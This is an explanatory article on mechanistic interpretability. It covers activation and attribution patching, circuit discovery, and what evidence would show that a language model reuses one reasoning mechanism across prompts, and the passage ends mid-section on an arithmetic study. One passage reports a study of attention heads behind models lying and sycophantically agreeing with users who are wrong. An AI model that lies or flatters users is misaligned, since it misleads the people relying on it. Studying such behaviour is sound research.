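# What it takes to show that a language model reuses a reasoning mechanism across prompts

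## How researchers intervene on the inside of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's outputs by its internal computations. Much of it concerns language models, which take a text (the prompt) and assign a score to every possible next piece of text. One open question is whether a model uses a single internal procedure to solve many differently worded problems. A model asked for 6 plus 9, and then for the month nine months after June, may add 6 and 9 both times, or it may have memorised the sum and a calendar fact. The answers would be 15 and March in both cases.

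A model's answers alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers change something inside the model while it runs and measure the effect on its output. Their methods rely on the structure of the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

### From a prompt to next-token scores

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of this process that later circuit studies adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every part of a layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the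 stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the last token of "The Colosseum is in", a head may put most of its attention weight on the position of "Colosseum" and copy information derived from the vector there. Separate sets of learned weights determine which positions a head reads from and what it copies. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a weighted combination of the vector's numbers, and adds their joint output to the stream. A layer consists of several heads running in parallel, followed by one MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits,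 and a standard rescaling turns them into probabilities.

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a feature or direction that some other method has learned from the model. Its activation is the value it takes on a particular prompt at a particular position. Because a head's output is one term in a sum, a researcher can remove or replace that term and then run the rest of the model. The later layers respond to the change, so the measured effect of altering a head in layer 5 includes whatever layers 6 and up then do differently.

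### Ablation and patching on one pair of prompts

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use a pair of prompts that differ in a single fact. The model should complete the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome" and the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", with "Paris". "Corrupted" means only that the fact under study has changed.

Researchers usually compare runs using a graded measure of the answer called the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". This measure isolates the choice between the two cities, because a component that raises all city names equally leaves it unchanged. It also suits the model's additive design, since a component that adds 1 to the difference adds about 1 whatever the other components contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point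 or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Suppose a researcher suspects one particular attention head of carrying the landmark's identity to the end of the sentence. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, untouched | 14 | 9 | +5 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, untouched | 10 | 13 | −3 | 0 |
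| Clean prompt, head set to zero | 9 | 7 | +2 | 0.63 |
| Corrupted prompt, head's activation from the clean run | 13 | 10 | +3 | 0.75 |
| Clean prompt, head's activation from the corrupted run | 12 | 11 | +1 | 0.5 |

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means running the clean prompt and overwriting the head's activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts (the choice can change the result). The logit difference falls from +5 to +2, so the head mattered. But both logits fell, "Rome" by 5 and "Paris" by 2, so the head may have been supporting city names in general as well as Rome in particular. Ablation can't separate these effects because it removes everything the head contributed at once.

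Patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a run that differs in one known respect. In the direction that researchers call denoising, they run the clean prompt and save the head's activation. They then run the corrupted prompt, overwrite the same head at the same position with the saved value, and let the later layers recompute. In the example the logit difference climbs from −3 to +3. To put results from different prompts on one scale, they divide the change by the full distance between the two untouched runs:

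normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Copying one head's activation restored (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75 of the gap. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this measure and its normalisation as standard practice.

In noising, the researcher does the reverse, saving the head's activation from the corrupted run and copying it into the clean run, so that the head carries information about the Louvre instead of the Colosseum. The difference drops from +5 to +1, and the formula gives (1 − (−3)) / 8 = 0.5, which means half of the gap remains.

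Denoising tests whether restoring the right activation is enough to bring the answer back, and noising tests whether the answer depends on that activation. Denoising does not show whether the head could produce the answer with the rest of the model disabled. The two effects can differ in size. In the example, restoring the head recovers 0.75 of the gap, but corrupting it removes only 0.5, as would happen if a second head also carried the landmark in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two extreme cases. If a later component needs correct input from both A and B, denoising A alone achieves nothing, while noising A breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, while noising A alone has no effect.

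Logit differences can also mislead. Suppose a patch lowers the "Paris" logit in the corrupted run from 13 to 10 and leaves "Rome" at 10. The difference rises from −3 to 0 and the normalised effect is 0.375, though the patch has restored nothing about Rome. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. Relying on a single prompt pair can also skew the result. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda examined GPT-2 Small, a small early model, on indirect object identification, a task used throughout the literature. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the next word should be "Mary". The model had a constant bias of about 1 logit towards "John", compared with a total logit difference of 3. Running each pair again with the clean and corrupted roles swapped cancels this bias.

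The larger limitation is that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one about the Colosseum finds components that handle the language and may miss those that recall the fact. Patching can't detect a step that runs identically on both prompts, such as determining that the answer should be a place. This matters for claims about reasoning because the choice of corrupted prompt determines which steps the experiment can find.

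### Estimating many patches at once

Each patch requires a full run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, too many to patch one by one. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the difference changes when that activation changes slightly. For denoising, the estimated effect of a patch is the clean activation minus the corrupted one, multiplied by the gradient in the corrupted run. Suppose the suspected head's activation were a single number, 1 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, with a gradient of 1.2. The estimate would be 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, whereas the real patch moved the difference by 6. Because one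 backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, the method needs only that pass and two ordinary runs to estimate the effects for all components. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold when patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Attribution patching makes errors because it extends a straight line from one point on a curve. Kramár and colleagues found two ways it overlooks important components. An attention weight may be so close to 0 or 1 that a small nudge does nothing, even though the full patch would change it a lot. Or a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers may nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating either one is large compared with their sum. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with real patches on 14 pairings of model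 and task. For the five most influential components, the average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the pairing. One GPT-2 head in the indirect-object task ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by estimate, so a shortlist of the top 20 heads by estimate would have left it out.

Using more prompts does not necessarily correct errors in a component's score. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, and that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. The same error can therefore make a component look unimportant on many prompts. Two scoring methods may also rank components differently. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared a gradient-based method with one that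 sends a different signal backwards through the network in place of the gradient. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same examples had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36.

Attribution scores are estimates that help researchers choose which components to test, and Nanda presented them that way. Researchers usually start with the largest estimate and work down the list, confirming each one with a real patch. This rules out components that only seemed important, but it misses important ones that never made the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effect they have missed.

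### Circuits and the grain at which researchers draw them

Such a search produces a circuit, a small set of components and the connections between them, proposed as the cause of a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the term operationally for a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. A circuit in this sense depends on the method used to find it, so a different threshold or a different way of corrupting the prompt may yield a different set of components.

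Researchers also have to choose the size of the pieces they intervene on. The largest pieces in common use are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The models that Li and Subramani studied, which have roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, contain between 234 and 1,188 of these, few enough to patch one by one. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Smaller pieces are appealing because a whole head or block plays many unrelated roles across different texts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*. Finding the same MLP block in two circuits is therefore only weak evidence that it does the same job in both.

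Neurons do not fully solve this, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to reproduce the MLP blocks' outputs using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match concepts that a person can name. However, the resulting circuit describes a substitute model rather than the original. With the largest set of features for their 18-layer test model, the substitute's top next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases. The researchers add correction terms to make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the two models may still compute those outputs differently. To test the circuit, they shift the original model's activations along a feature's direction and check whether the later changes follow the proposed circuit.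 The changes mostly followed it, with some deviations.

### Readable information and used information

Reading activations is much easier than intervening on them. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from an activation. If a probe can recover the number 15 from the residual stream while the model works out which month comes nine months after June, this suggests that the model adds 6 and 9 before arriving at "March".

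A probe can find a sum in the residual stream even if the model doesn't use it to answer. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, information added to the stream stays there unless a later component removes it. Each attention head works with only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so one component can write along directions that another never reads. The sum 15 could stay in the stream up to the last layer while the model answers from a memorised calendar fact. A probe would still find the 15, because its training searches every direction for whatever predicts the label. So a probe could decode the sum in two kinds of problem even if the model uses it in only one.

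*PatchLens* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that read a model's internal state and patching, which changes it. To test whether the model uses the 15, a researcher would take a run in which the sum was 13, copy only the part of the activation that encodes the sum into the original run, and see whether the answer changes from "March" to "January". A change to "January" would be strong evidence that some later component uses that value. If the answer stays "March", the 15 may have been unused, or a second copy elsewhere in the model may have preserved the answer.

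## What the claim of reuse says, and why shared components do not establish it

If copying in a different sum changes a model's answer to a prompt from "March" to "January", the model was using a sum on that prompt. But reuse is a claim about at least two prompts. Suppose a model completes both "Nine months after June comes the month of" and "A lease signed in June runs for nine months, so it ends in" with "March". The claim that the model reuses a mechanism could mean any of four things, each harder to show than the one before.

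### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | What it asserts about the two June prompts | How it can hold while the next claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared activity | The same components have large activations on both | A component can write information that nothing later reads |
| Shared importance | Changing these components changes the answer on both | A head may carry "June" on one prompt and "nine" on the other |
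| Shared computation | The components do the same operation on both, such as adding two numbers | Different later components may read the sum, or nothing may read it on one of the prompts |
| Shared step | The components compute the sum 15 on both, and the same later components turn it into "March" | |

The claim that a language model reuses a reasoning mechanism means that it uses the same step across prompts, because a mechanism includes what its components read, what they compute and what then uses the result. The computed value can differ between prompts, but if two prompts both ask for the month four months after February, the same components should produce 6, for June, on both. Only an intervention on that value can show whether they do.

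Anyone claiming reuse should also specify which part of the computation is reused. The plain sum "6 plus 9 equals" doesn't involve months, so its computation must diverge from that of the June prompts at some point after the addition. A model could reuse its addition mechanism for the plain sum without reusing the conversion to a month.

### Other reasons for two circuits to look alike

Suppose researchers find a circuit for each of the two June prompts, and the circuits share most of their components. A shared step would explain this overlap, but so would several less interesting facts about the model.

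Both prompts end in the name of a month, so components that raise the logits of month names would belong to both circuits however the model arrived at March. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, which took heads chosen on symbolic prompts and tested them on prompts in ordinary language. The heads had some effect on the new prompts, which supports partial reuse. But both kinds of prompt require a yes or no answer, so the comparison can't distinguish shared weighing of evidence from shared processing of the answer.

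The prompts may also have the same format. If both consist of a question followed by "Answer:", the same heads may copy information from the question to the final position, even if the model then uses that information differently in each case. Some components also matter for almost any task. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit.

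Finally, the model may have two shortcuts that happen to give the same answer. It could complete the first prompt by recalling a memorised association between June, nine and March, and the lease prompt by counting back three months from June. Both procedures need "June" and "nine" at the final position, and both output a month, so their circuits could look similar.

Together, these explanations can account for a large overlap. In an invented example, two circuits each have 20 components, of which 8 carry words to the final position, 7 select and output a month, and 5 do the calendar reasoning. If the circuits share all 15 carrying and output components and no others, they have 75% of their components in common, but none of the shared components does any reasoning.

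### The argument from overlap

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, calls overlap between the circuits of different tasks "established evidence of shared computation". In the model Gemma-3-12B, any two of its grading tasks had about half or more of their circuit components in common. Getting from a figure like that to a shared mechanism takes four premises:

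1. The search found the components that produce the answer on each task.
2. The circuits share more components than chance and general importance would explain.
3. A component that belongs to both circuits does the same job in both.
4. The shared components include the ones that do the reasoning, and they pass on their results in the same way.

The premise about the search is doubtful, because changing the scoring method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one of them. When Li and Subramani applied two scoring methods to the same task, the resulting circuits had an index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 when they applied one of those methods to two different tasks.

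Chance is the easiest alternative to exclude. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads involved in lying with those involved in sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. It checks whether they overlap more than randomly selected heads would, including when the random selection matches the layers the heads come from. But if a few heads matter on every task, two circuits will share more heads than random selection predicts, even with layers matched. The study therefore also requires a shared head to write in a similar direction on both tasks, and it tests the effect on behaviour separately.

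Such a condition is needed because one component can do different jobs. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that represent which task the model is performing. On average, 73% of a task's heads recurred when the style of prompting changed. The study also notes that a head may serve several tasks and produce a different output on each. The 73% is persuasive because the recurring heads also produced the same outputs under both styles.

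A head may produce the same output on two prompts from different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. Its method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each head that attends strongly to a token, it finds the earlier components, and the directions they write along, whose removal would stop the head from attending to that token. It then repeats this on those earlier components.

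They applied this to the indirect-object task, using two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed many smaller clusters that corresponded to the wording. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had earlier reported subtle differences between GPT-2 Small's circuits for the two name orders.

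Both GPT-2 clusters include head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), which copies the recipient's name to the output. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the recipient comes first, so the same cue would select the wrong name. In this prompt, the head receives more general signals about repetition and parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. However, the head's combined inputs in the two clusters had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions, and this difference doesn't depend on the descriptions.

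So GPT-2 Small appears to copy the name in the same way across these prompts, but it works out which name to copy in two different ways. Whether that counts as reuse depends on which part of the computation the claim covers. Franco and colleagues found a related split in the multilingual model mGPT. Its components recurred across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

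### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

Showing the last premise, that the shared components include those that do the reasoning, requires knowing what each component does. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, worked this out head by head for two tasks. They were responding to a common criticism of circuit analysis, that each circuit explains only how the model does one task.

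One task was indirect object identification, with sentences like the one about John giving Mary the bag. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name on all 1,000 examples. The other task was Colored Objects. Each prompt gave one solved example, then described objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

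To find the circuits, Merullo and colleagues used path patching. This variant of patching lets a head's changed output reach one chosen later component while the other heads keep their original values. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and continued backwards through the model.

On the name task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads read this information and write a signal that steers later heads away from "John". Mover heads then copy the name they attend to most, which is now "Mary". A negative mover head attends to "John" and lowers its logit.

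On the colour task, heads at the same early stage detect that "pencil" occurs again in the question. Content-gatherer heads bring this information to the final position, where it steers the mover heads towards the right colour. Merullo and colleagues tested the content gatherers' role by blocking their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to what random guessing among three colours would give. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers left it at 49.9%.

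The two circuits shared 25 heads. The name task also used three inhibition heads and the negative mover, while the colour task also used three content gatherers, so 25 of the 32 heads used in total (78%) were shared. The shared heads made up 86% of the name circuit and 89% of the colour circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two.

Merullo and colleagues also mapped the circuits for two tasks that they expected to be less similar. The circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year had 18 components, of which 3 were also in the name circuit and 4 in the colour circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, and 4 of them, all mover heads, were also in both the name and colour circuits. In this real model, then, some of the same heads output the answer in all three tasks, even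 though the model has to recall the capital from memory and the name and colour are already in the prompt.

The name and colour circuits share much more than that, including the heads that detect repetition. But the seven heads that differ include all those that pass on the choice between candidates. One circuit rules out the wrong name, while the other points to the right colour. If choosing between candidates is the reasoning in these tasks, the 78% overlap does not include the reasoning.

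### What the repair showed

The inhibition heads show that a component can be active on two tasks without being useful in both. They were active on the colour task too, but they attended to right and wrong colour words alike, and patching other activations into them improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%.

Merullo and colleagues then tried to make these heads behave as they do on the name task. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, with half of each head's attention on each colour. Accuracy on Colored Objects rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

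The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of reuse than they look, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers would improve accuracy even if the rest of the name circuit were not involved.

The changes in the mover heads are more telling, because the intervention did not alter these heads directly. If the name circuit works as described, better inhibition should reduce their attention to the wrong colours. That attention did fall, by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the heads' contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. These figures come from the 496 examples that the model had already answered correctly. Across all the unaltered heads, those that mattered most before the intervention also tended to gain most from it, with a rank correlation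 of 0.69.

The repair showed that a signal from the inhibition heads steers the mover heads whether the candidates are names or colours. This confirmed a prediction from the name task on prompts with different content and structure. The overlap could not have shown this effect, because a count of shared heads does not measure how one group of heads affects another.

However, the repair shows what the model can do when someone supplies the signal. Without the repair, GPT-2 Medium does not use its inhibition heads to choose colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question names arrives too late in the network for these heads to use. The evidence for reuse in the unaltered model therefore comes from the repetition-detecting and mover heads, and it suggests that the model uses a different set of heads to choose between candidates.

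### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap doesn't establish that a model uses different mechanisms, either. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the connections in Gemma-2-2b on 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. Grouping the kinds with similar rankings of connections gave about five families. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from those with the longer number second, and Sun inferred that the model doesn't treat *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. Accuracy also differed by more than 20% between some mirrored pairs, which fits this reading. But the five or so families appeared when the cut-off for similarity was a rank correlation of 0.6, and with a cut-off of 0.4 there was only one. Different rankings could also arise if the model has several routes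 for the same computation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that possibility by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, defined by how often the words occur in the training data, or from a control mixture. The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched each model for a circuit three times in each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. Their search goes through the connections between components and drops each one whose removal barely changes the output.

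The circuits look specialised when compared by their connections. In the largest model, only 15% of the connections found in at least one condition appeared in every condition, and circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Circuits for rare words were also consistently larger in the four models above 70M.

If the differences reflected specialised mechanisms, connections found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the core common to all five conditions, added the connections unique to one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band.

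The common core was also a poor guide to the mechanism. By itself, it kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit's accuracy in all models above 70M parameters. Requiring a reused connection to appear in every circuit would therefore have excluded most of the working mechanism.

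Redundancy would explain the pattern. When two connections carry the same information, the search can drop either one, and a small difference between prompts determines which one it keeps. Repeated searches on the same band support this explanation. In the largest model, they found circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.39, barely more overlap than between circuits from different bands, although the circuits performed almost equally well on each other's prompts.

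Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts. In models larger than 70M parameters, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activation at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same when the two prompts came from different bands. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the result is better evidence that the bands share an encoding of answers than that they share a way of computing them.

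These results would mean little if the method could never detect two mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. The opening token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table memorised in training. In six of the ten models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The method separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between searches, while the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

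Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude only that they found no reliable evidence of different computations for different frequencies. Their tests could miss effects below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The main form of ablation did show a small advantage, 1.6 to 2.9 points, for a circuit's own frequency band. Setting the removed activations to zero shrank this advantage to at most 1.2 points, but also left the larger models near chance. Replacing the activations with average values gave an advantage of 4.8 to 6.9 points in the three largest models, but it was not statistically significant in any model. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found broad transfer, with a slight but statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own band in one of five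 models. All the pretrained models belong to the Pythia family, and a mechanism deliberately trained into a tiny transformer may be easier to detect than one that arose in ordinary training.

This is consistent with the clusters that Franco and colleagues found. Swapping the order of two names changes which cues identify the recipient, whereas changing the frequency of words leaves the copying rule intact. The difference at head 9.9 is also in the signals it receives, a finer level than the connections that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared. But as Bayat Makou and colleagues note, nobody has run a transfer test on the prompt clusters, so we don't know how far the clusters reflect different computations.

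Comparing only the most important heads for each task can also miss shared behaviour. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the name task with the ten for the colour task in larger versions of GPT-2. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten heads on XL's name-task list also acted as mover heads on colour prompts, and a fifth acted as a negative mover on both tasks.

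A model can organise its components similarly on different tasks without reusing a mechanism. *Weight Patching* (2026) found the same division of labour between heads and neurons across six instruction-following tasks, but the components involved differed partly between tasks. A model that runs the same algorithm in two separate sets of components has two copies of a mechanism. Reuse requires the same components to carry out the computation on both prompts, but two searches may find different parts of that computation. Overlap between discovered circuits is therefore neither enough to establish reuse nor required for it, though it remains a reasonable way to choose components to test.

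## Choosing candidates on prompts the model has mastered

A candidate is a set of components that researchers choose using one group of prompts (the selection prompts) and then keep unchanged for testing. Circuits can supply one. The choice of selection prompts matters because a search returns components even when the model answers wrongly or guesses, and those components may have nothing to do with the reasoning under study.

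### Why failed prompts mislead a search

One problem is that a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs inflates the normalised effect. In the Colosseum example the gap was 8, so a patch that happened to shift the logit difference by 0.3 would score about 0.04. If a model can't solve a problem, its logit differences might be +0.2 on the clean prompt and −0.1 on the corrupted one. The gap is then only 0.3, so the same accidental shift would score 1, as if the patch had fully restored the behaviour. Over many such prompts, noise would largely determine how the components rank.

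When a model is confidently wrong, the search can find a real effect, but that effect is the cause of the error. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits for indirect object identification reproduce GPT-2 Small's mistakes as well as its correct answers. When they replaced activations outside each circuit with averages, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Restoring 63 more combinations of attention head and position raised one circuit's agreement on errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts, and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

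Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of 137 prompts. A search on those errors would tend to pick out heads that carry information about the object, and the circuit for correct answers mostly doesn't need those heads.

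A wrong answer doesn't prove that the mechanism is absent, though. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models close brackets in short lines of code. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head promoted the right number of brackets almost every time, compared with 96% for the whole model. Other components promoted wrong numbers, and in the weaker models they often outweighed the correct ones. Amplifying the more reliable components raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% in some models. The repair of GPT-2 Medium on Colored Objects, from a baseline of 49.6%, also suggests that a failing model can contain useful components. So the only reason to start with prompts the model answers reliably is that the mechanism is easier to find when nothing is overriding it.

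### Four checks for mastery

Behavioural mastery is a stricter standard than a correct answer. The model must stay correct when a researcher changes things that should not matter, and its answer must change when something relevant does. Applied to the lease prompt, whose answer is "March", the checks look like this:

| Check | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword, reorder or rename | "A nine-month contract starts in June, so it finishes in" | "March" |
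| Change the answer | "A lease signed in June runs for seven months, so it ends in" | "January", with "March" still correct on the original |
| Remove a premise | "A lease signed in June runs for some months, so it ends in" | No reliable preference for "March" |
| Rule out memory | "A lease signed in June runs for 57 months, so it ends in" | "March", though the model must also discard four whole years |

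Stability under rewording is weak evidence by itself. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examines MNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their performance after the researchers deleted every noun. The three most robust models held up best under such changes on problems that a model could solve from the hypothesis alone. If a shortcut ignores half of a problem, changing that half will usually leave the model's answer the same.

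Pairs with different answers catch some of these shortcuts. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one, Ali turns on the stove, and the model must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The models did well when the soup was on the stove, but they, like people, tended to fail when it was on the table and the intended answer was "colder". A search that used only the stove version could return components that link "stove" with "warmer". Requiring both answers to be right would exclude the pair when a model fails the table version.

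A model that answers both prompts in a pair correctly must be using the words that differ between them, since the prompts are otherwise identical, but it does not have to use the rest. If every selection prompt started in June, a model could answer the nine-month and seven-month versions correctly by associating each number with a month, without using "June". Researchers therefore have to vary or remove each premise separately.

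Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, did this for questions that combine two facts. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tested the shortened prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model completed either one with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model.

A model probably won't indicate that a premise is missing. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested models on linguistic puzzles with one necessary example removed. The models almost never declined to answer, although they were instructed to do so when they had too little information, and their scores fell only slightly. On a two-option question, a model without the premise will be right about half the time by guessing. "Wrong or undecided" must therefore mean accuracy near chance over many prompts, or a logit difference near zero.

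Removing a premise doesn't reveal whether a model has memorised the answer to the complete problem. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude such cases by searching about 4.8 billion documents. They used these documents as a stand-in for the models' training data, which most developers don't release. They dropped any question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document, because a model could have learned to associate the two directly. In an earlier dataset, 85% of the questions allowed this shortcut. The models of the time combined two facts without writing out the steps about a third as often on the filtered questions as on comparable unfiltered ones.

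Calendar problems are poorly suited to this check because twelve starting months and twelve lengths give only 144 combinations, and a model could have memorised them all. Adding three three-digit numbers gives 729 million combinations. A model may still have memorised single-digit sums, but it would need some procedure to combine them.

### How many correct answers are luck

Guessing matters most when a question has two options. Suppose a model answers 80% of such questions correctly, and it either solves a question or picks an answer at random. If it solves a fraction *s*, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *s* = 0.6. Out of 100 questions, the model solves 60, guesses on 40 and gets 20 of those right. So 20 of its 80 correct answers, a quarter, are lucky guesses.

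If the model has to get four independent variants of each question right, the 60 solved questions still pass, but each guessed question passes with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. About 2.5 of the 40 guessed questions get through, so the share of passing questions that were guessed falls to 2.5/62.5, or 4%. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives the general rule that the chance of guessing all *N* independent questions correctly, with *k* options each, is *k*^(−*N*).

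Independence matters here because a model that answers "yes" whenever it is unsure will give the same guess to all four paraphrases. If half the questions have "yes" as their answer, 20 of the 40 guessed questions pass and the lucky share is still a quarter. Using two variants with the answer "yes" and two with "no" fixes this, because a constant answer can't pass.

Requiring correct answers on more variants also rejects more problems that the model can solve properly. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) favours ten correct answers out of ten before crediting a model with knowledge. A model that solves a problem properly but slips on 5% of variants, independently each time, would pass that ten-variant filter only 60% of the time, compared with 81% for a four-variant filter.

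*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position on open-ended questions. It argues that because there are thousands of possible wrong answers, answering one of several paraphrases correctly is strong evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge or reasoning pattern. That is a reasonable claim about what the model can do, but a circuit search requires that the mechanism operated on the prompts being searched, and success on one paraphrase doesn't establish that it operated on the rest.

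### Arithmetic in digits and in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, provide direct evidence that a circuit's value depends on whether the model could solve the problems used to find it. They took 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and gave them 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits. One might appear as "44 + 22 =" and as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", with equivalents in Spanish and Italian.

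To find the circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a version that swapped the plus and minus signs. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron, at the last position of the prompt, contributed to the model's preference for the original problem's answer over the swapped version's. They took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit.

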